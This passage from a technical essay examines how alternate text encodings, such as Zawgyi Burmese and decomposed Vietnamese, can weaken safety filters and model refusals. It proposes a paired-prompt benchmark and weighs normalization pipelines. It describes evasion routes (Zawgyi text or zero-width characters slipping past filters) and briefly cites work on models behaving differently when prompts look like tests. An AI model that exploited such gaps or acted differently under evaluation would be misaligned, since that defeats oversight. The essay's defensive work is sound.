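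*Script Gap* (2025) found a similar problem in medicine. Models that had to judge how urgently someone needed care performed 8.6% worse on average when people wrote Indian languages in Latin letters. Their written reasoning often described the symptoms correctly, so they seemed to interpret the message properly but didn't act on it reliably.

These results make a gap between encodings plausible, but they don't show how large it would be. People spell Bengali in many ways when they use Latin letters, while decomposed Vietnamese follows strict rules and should be easier to learn. Zawgyi could be harder than either. A model may also have seen a great deal of recent text in Latin letters but little Zawgyi written after 2019.

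### The missing experiment

A direct test would give models and filters the same prompts in different encodings. The South-East Asian benchmark would be a good source because native speakers wrote part of it as pairs of prompts, one safe and one harmful, on the same local subject, including about 215 pairs in Burmese. Researchers would convert the Burmese prompts to Zawgyi and the Vietnamese ones to NFC, NFD and perhaps the half-composed form that Microsoft's keyboard produces.

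Researchers would then need to check whether the model understands the variants. Asking it to translate the harmful prompts into English might not work, since it may refuse. They could ask it to translate the matched safe prompts instead, which cover the same subjects. The safe prompts also serve as controls, since a model that refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often isn't distinguishing between them.

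Three hypothetical models show why all these measurements are necessary. Each cell gives the result in standard Burmese, then in Zawgyi:

| Model | Safe prompts understood | Harmful prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95%, 92% | 94%, 60% | 4%, 4% |
| B | 95%, 20% | 94%, 60% | 4%, 55% |
| C | 95%, 92% | 94%, 93% | 4%, 45% |

Models A and B refuse the same share of harmful prompts in Zawgyi, but only A has a serious safety gap, because B mostly can't read Zawgyi and refuses harmless requests almost as often as harmful ones. Model C is safe but would frustrate Zawgyi users, a problem that a test with only harmful prompts would not reveal.

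The study should include several models with different tokenizers and run each prompt more than once, because a model may refuse a request one time and answer it the next. Qwen3 would be a useful check in the Vietnamese part, since any difference beyond chance would mean that the software had skipped its NFC step or the experiment had a mistake.

Burmese speakers should grade the replies, since automatic judges are weak in Burmese. They should see every reply in standard Unicode, without knowing which version of the prompt produced it. The prompts should resemble ordinary messages, because if a model refuses more when a prompt looks like a test, the results could hide a difference in refusals between the versions. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) examines whether models act differently in Indian languages when a prompt looks like a test.

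Because the prompts come in pairs, the analysis can focus on pairs with different outcomes. Suppose that, of 215 harmful prompts, a model refuses 20 only in standard Burmese and 5 only in Zawgyi. Its refusal rate is 7 percentage points lower in Zawgyi. If encoding made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 times in 1,000, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

Testing the filters would take much less work. The prompts already have labels, so nobody has to grade replies, and a small team could probably run several filters on both encodings in a day.

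## Converting text before it is checked, and what conversion costs

A service can remove most of these differences by converting every message to one form before a filter or a model processes it. This takes little computation and is safe where Unicode defines the spellings as equivalent, as in Vietnamese. It is riskier in Burmese, because software first has to infer the encoding, and a mistake turns readable text into nonsense.

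### The steps in order

A chatbot that receives messages in many languages could handle each one like this:

1. Save the message exactly as it arrived.
2. Estimate its language and, if it is in the Myanmar script, its encoding.
3. Convert Zawgyi to standard Unicode.
4. Apply NFC.
5. Apply the rules for that script or language, such as one that replaces the two-part Hindi आ, then apply NFC again.
6. Give the same text to the filter and the model.

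The filter's word list has to go through the same conversion, or its entries may not match.

Saving the original text lets the service undo a bad conversion. People who handle appeals may need to see what the writer typed, and anyone who retrains the detector will need it too. The Unicode Consortium advises websites to convert Zawgyi and display the converted text, but a site can do that and still keep the original.

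NFC is useful in standard Burmese too. The common word နှင့် ("and") ends in a dot below, U+1037, and an asat, U+103A. Typists may enter them in either order, and the two orders are canonically equivalent. NFC always puts the dot first. Without NFC, a word list would need two entries for every word with this ending.

The Unicode Consortium guarantees that applying NFC a second time changes nothing. A Zawgyi converter, however, corrupts text that is already in standard Unicode, so if several programs handle a message, the service should record when one of them has converted it.

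### What goes wrong in another order

Script-specific rules can corrupt Zawgyi text if they run before the converter. In Zawgyi, the name of Myanmar starts with U+103B, the medial r. A rule written for standard Unicode would treat this as a medial y with no consonant to attach to. If the rule deletes stray signs, it removes the r before the converter can move it to the right place.

NFC does less damage if it runs too early, because it leaves most Zawgyi text unchanged. But it puts the dot below (U+1037) before U+103A, which in Zawgyi is the medial y and belongs before the dot. If the converter doesn't swap them back, the order stays wrong. A later NFC pass can't fix this, because the medial y in standard Unicode has combining class 0 and is never reordered.

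Step 5 applies NFC a second time because a script rule can leave the text no longer in NFC. Suppose a rule replaces the dotless alef maksura in the Arabic word for "leader" with an ordinary yeh. If a separate hamza follows, the text now contains U+064A U+0654, which NFC would write as U+0626. A word list in NFC won't match the text until the service normalizes it again.

When a message arrives in several parts, the service should detect the encoding of each part before joining them, because one part may be in Zawgyi and the next in standard Unicode. It should apply NFC only after joining them.

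This sequence should not include NFKC. Whistler explains that a chain of normalizations has the same effect as a single one, and that the result is a compatibility form if any step in the chain used one. Applying NFC after NFKC therefore can't restore the distinctions that NFKC removed. A filter that needs NFKC should apply it to a separate copy of the text.

### When only one program gets the converted text

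The worst arrangement is to convert the text for the model but not for the filter. A threat written in Zawgyi then passes the filter, which doesn't recognize it, and reaches the model as Burmese in standard Unicode. This can happen by accident if one team adds a converter to the chatbot to improve its answers and another team maintains the filter.

Converting text only for the filter is safer when the detector is right, but it can let harmful messages through when the detector is wrong. Suppose the detector mistakes a harmful message in Shan for Zawgyi. The filter receives garbled text and lets it through, while the model receives the original and may understand it. If both had received the garbled version, the user would have got a useless reply but no dangerous help. Giving the filter and the model the same text therefore makes detection errors less dangerous, though Shan speakers with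 harmless requests still get worse service.

The order is reversed for the model's reply. A filter should check the reply in standard Unicode before the service converts it for a phone that uses Zawgyi.

Large companies may find it hard to apply any of this everywhere, since they may have no single pipeline for all their content, as Facebook found.

### Checking both readings

When the detector is uncertain, a filter can check the message twice, once as typed and once as converted from Zawgyi, and flag it if either version looks harmful. Google's search engine did something similar with queries whose encoding was uncertain. In a filter, though, the second check adds another chance of a false alarm.

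Suppose a service has 10,000 messages that the detector can't classify and that conversion would change. Of these, 100 are harmful. When the filter checks the right reading, it catches 80% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It flags 1% of wrong readings, because garbled text occasionally matches something by chance. If the service checks only the more likely reading, that reading is right 70% of the time.

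With both readings, the share of harmless messages that the filter flags is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

where *a* is its false alarm rate on right readings and *b* the rate on wrong ones, assuming that the two kinds of error are independent. Here that gives 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or 2.98%. The table also shows what happens if the filter is suspicious of unfamiliar text and flags 10% of wrong readings:

| Wrong readings flagged | Method | Harmful messages caught | False alarms |
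|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | likelier reading only | 56 | 168 |
| 1% | both readings | 80 | 295 |
| 10% | likelier reading only | 59 | 436 |
| 10% | both readings | 82 | 1,168 |

Checking both readings produces about 5 extra false alarms for each additional harmful message caught in the first case, and about 32 in the second. A service that sends flagged messages to a human reviewer might accept 5, but 32 would be hard to justify for anything except the most serious threats. These rates are invented, but a team could measure the real ones by giving its filter wrong readings of harmless messages.

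The method should apply only to messages whose encoding is uncertain. According to Carr and colleagues, Google had to try 3% of queries both ways. If the same share held here, the 10,000 uncertain messages would come from a total of about 333,000. Checking both readings of all 333,000 would add more than 3,000 false alarms at the lower false-alarm rate, nearly all on messages whose encoding was clear.

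A filter can check both readings of a message, but the chatbot has to answer one of them. If neither reading looks harmful, the service can give the model the more likely one, which the filter has already checked. It could also ask the user which reading they meant, or use the phone's encoding as evidence if the app reports it. That evidence is imperfect because people paste text from elsewhere.

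### The dispute over normalization

Researchers disagree about whether even NFC is always a good idea, and each side has an experiment to support its view. Gorman and Pinter recommend that everyone apply one normalization form consistently, and say that any of the four will do. Van der Goot replies that normalization discards information and that developers should use it only where it helps.

Gorman and Pinter tested NFKC on a Hindi treebank from a 2017 competition in dependency parsing, the task of working out which word in a sentence depends on which. They trained a parser called UDPipe on the original data, and again after applying NFKC to both the training and the test sentences, keeping the other settings the same. The score counts a word as correct if the parser links it to the right word and names the right grammatical relation. With NFKC, the score rose from 87.09 to 87.38, a 2.25%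 reduction in errors.

Contrary to the paper's description, NFKC separates the nukta from letters such as ढ़, so the parser improved when every nukta was a separate code point. Martin (2025) wrote on the Unicode mailing list that the designers of NFC had followed experts who favoured the separated form in Devanagari. Having one spelling for each word helped the parser because the word2vec program used in the experiment learns a separate representation for each spelling in its input.

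The gain is plausible, but the paper reports only one score for each version, with no range over repeated runs. NFKC also merges some characters that NFC keeps separate, so the nukta may not explain all of the gain.

van der Goot tested language identification, in which a program has to name the language of a text. The data covered 2,307 languages with 1,000 texts each. The program was a simple classifier that checks which sequences of one to five characters occur in a text and combines their probabilities. Its average accuracy was 91.75% on the original text and 91.70% after NFC, a difference of one text in 2,000. The original text did better in all ten runs, each with a different split of the data, and a statistical test found the difference significant.

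Van der Goot suggests that spelling reflects the input method. If people type é as one code point in one language and as two in another, the separate accent is a clue to the language, and NFC removes it. The clue might instead come from the publishers' software, which would make it less useful on text from other sources. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Both results can be right because the two programs do different jobs. The parser has to recognise a word however someone typed it, so variant spellings only make that harder. The language identifier has to work out where a text came from, and the spelling is evidence of that. A safety filter is much more like the parser, because a threat means the same thing whichever keyboard produced it, so Gorman and Pinter's advice is better for filters. A service can still use both findings by identifying the language from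 the original text and normalizing afterwards.

Both effects are probably small because normalization rarely changes the text. The first proposal for what became NFC, which Martin quotes, was meant to leave most identifiers then in use unchanged.

For language models, van der Goot proposes normalizing only part of the training data, but doesn't test this.

Normalizing half of the training data might not work well for rare variants. If 1% of the Vietnamese in the data were decomposed, only 0.5% would remain so. Developers who want a model to read decomposed Vietnamese would do better to convert some composed text to NFD.

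Most services use models that someone else has trained. Gorman and Pinter note that it is often hard to learn how the developers prepared the text, and that changing a finished model's tokenizer is not straightforward. These services should try both forms before choosing one. If a model was trained without normalization, the single-code-point ढ़ may have been more common in its training data than the two-part spelling, and NFC would then convert the character to the rarer spelling.

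### Text that conversion damages

NFKC can change quantities. It turns the single character ¼ into a 1, a fraction slash and a 4, so "1¼ tablets" becomes "11⁄4 tablets", which a reader or a model could take for eleven quarters. This is a good reason not to give a chatbot NFKC text, even though Altıntaş and colleagues found in their tests that a normalizer of this kind helped one small model a great deal with styled letters.

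Deleting zero-width joiners and non-joiners is tempting, because people can hide them inside banned words. But some languages need them:

| Language | Correct text | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Persian | نام‌های, "names of" | نامهای, the same letters as "a letter" (نامه‌ای) without its non-joiner |
| Malayalam, older encoding | അവന്‍, "he" | അവന്, "to him" |
| Sinhala | ශ්‍රී, the "Sri" in Sri Lanka | ශ්රී, a misspelling |

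Gorman and Pinter say the Sinhala joiner prevents letters from combining, but in this word it makes them combine. They also report that the vocabulary of mT5, a multilingual model from Google, lacks both characters, presumably because a cleaning program had removed them from the training text. Researchers who tested mT5 on converting South Asian languages from Latin letters to their own scripts found that it covered Malayalam, Telugu, Marathi and Sinhala poorly.

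When text in a language such as Shan, Mon or Karen is mistaken for Zawgyi, conversion garbles it. Even at the 1% limit that Myanmar Tools gives for automatic conversion, 500 of 50,000 Shan messages would be garbled. That limit is an overall figure, so the rate could be higher in a single language.

People notice such errors on the screen. Karen speakers complained to Facebook in 2025. That March, Paw Paw's petition *Promote Accurate Representation of Karen Language on Facebook in Wisconsin* asked the company to fix how it displayed the language. Paw Paw doesn't name the cause, which could have been false detection or a missing font.

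Nobody would notice the same error in a filter, because the message looks normal to its writer and readers and only the filter's copy is garbled. Facebook may still convert text for its classifiers, a separate use of the converter that the update from Saw Aung Myin doesn't cover. A company that does this should regularly have speakers of the minority languages check a sample of the converted copies.

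Removing accents and vowel signs changes more text than any of the other steps. Greek νόμος ("law") and νομός ("county") differ only in the position of the accent, so both become νομος. Gorman and Pinter mention GreekBERT, a model trained entirely on text without accents, which does poorly at analysing the forms of words, perhaps for this reason. They also report that software that restores the marks still gets just over 10% of words wrong in Hebrew.

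Removing marks has some advantages. An older LLaMA tokenizer split an Arabic sentence from the Quran into 62 tokens with its vowel signs and 28 without them. A medical model, BioMistral, defined Romanian terms better when they had no marks, probably because people often leave the marks out in everyday writing. Marks can also cause errors in a translation system that has rarely encountered them. MarianNMT correctly translated the Russian for "they fall" into Hebrew when it had no stress mark, but translated it as "grow" when it had one. It made the opposite mistake with a similar verb.

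A Vietnamese filter might reasonably keep one copy of the text without marks, since people typing in a hurry leave them out. It should treat a match in that copy as weak evidence, because many harmless words will match too.

### Alternatives to conversion

Developers can train the filter on several variants of the text instead of converting its input. For Burmese, they could convert labelled posts from standard Unicode to Zawgyi and train on both versions. The labels stay the same, so nobody has to review the posts again. The filter needs no separate detector, and a mistaken conversion can't garble Shan text before it reaches the filter.

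This training has two disadvantages. Every filter and model needs it, while one converter can serve them all, and converted posts lack the irregular spellings of real Zawgyi. A word list can't learn from examples. Some short messages stay ambiguous however much the filter has learned, though a classifier that reads the previous messages in a conversation could resolve some of them.

For a service that already has a converter, variant training is probably most useful as a backup. If the detector misses a Zawgyi message, a filter trained on both encodings may still catch it.

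Byte-level models are a weaker alternative. Gorman and Pinter think they may cope with inconsistent encoding better than models with larger tokens, but they still receive the variants as different bytes. New ways of assigning bytes to characters wouldn't change this. Van der Goot gave the shortest codes to the most frequent characters and stored a sample of 1,742 combinations of language and script in about 11% fewer bytes. That saves computing time, but a composed and a decomposed ệ would still have different codes. Van der Goot also suggests a shared code for unknown characters in each script, which would let a model recognise that an unknown character was Burmese, but not which letter it was.

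Models that read text as pictures come closest to removing the problem for Vietnamese. A program draws the text in a font and the model processes the pixels, so all five ways of storing ệ should look the same if the font places separate accents correctly. These models would also merge many look-alikes that NFC keeps separate, such as the Persian and Arabic yeh in the middle of a word. van der Goot notes that they need no normalization or tokenizer, though their developers have to choose how much of the picture the model processes at a time. Gorman and Pinter add that any program that changes the text before it is drawn can still cause problems.

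Converting text to pictures doesn't solve the problem of Zawgyi, because no single font displays both Zawgyi and Unicode correctly. The drawing program has to choose a font, so it has to guess the encoding, just as a converter does. It could draw each uncertain message in both fonts and give the model both pictures. One would usually be jumbled, and a model that reads Burmese well might be good at recognising which. If the model instead flagged anything harmful in either picture, it would face the same trade-off with false alarms as a filter that checks both readings.
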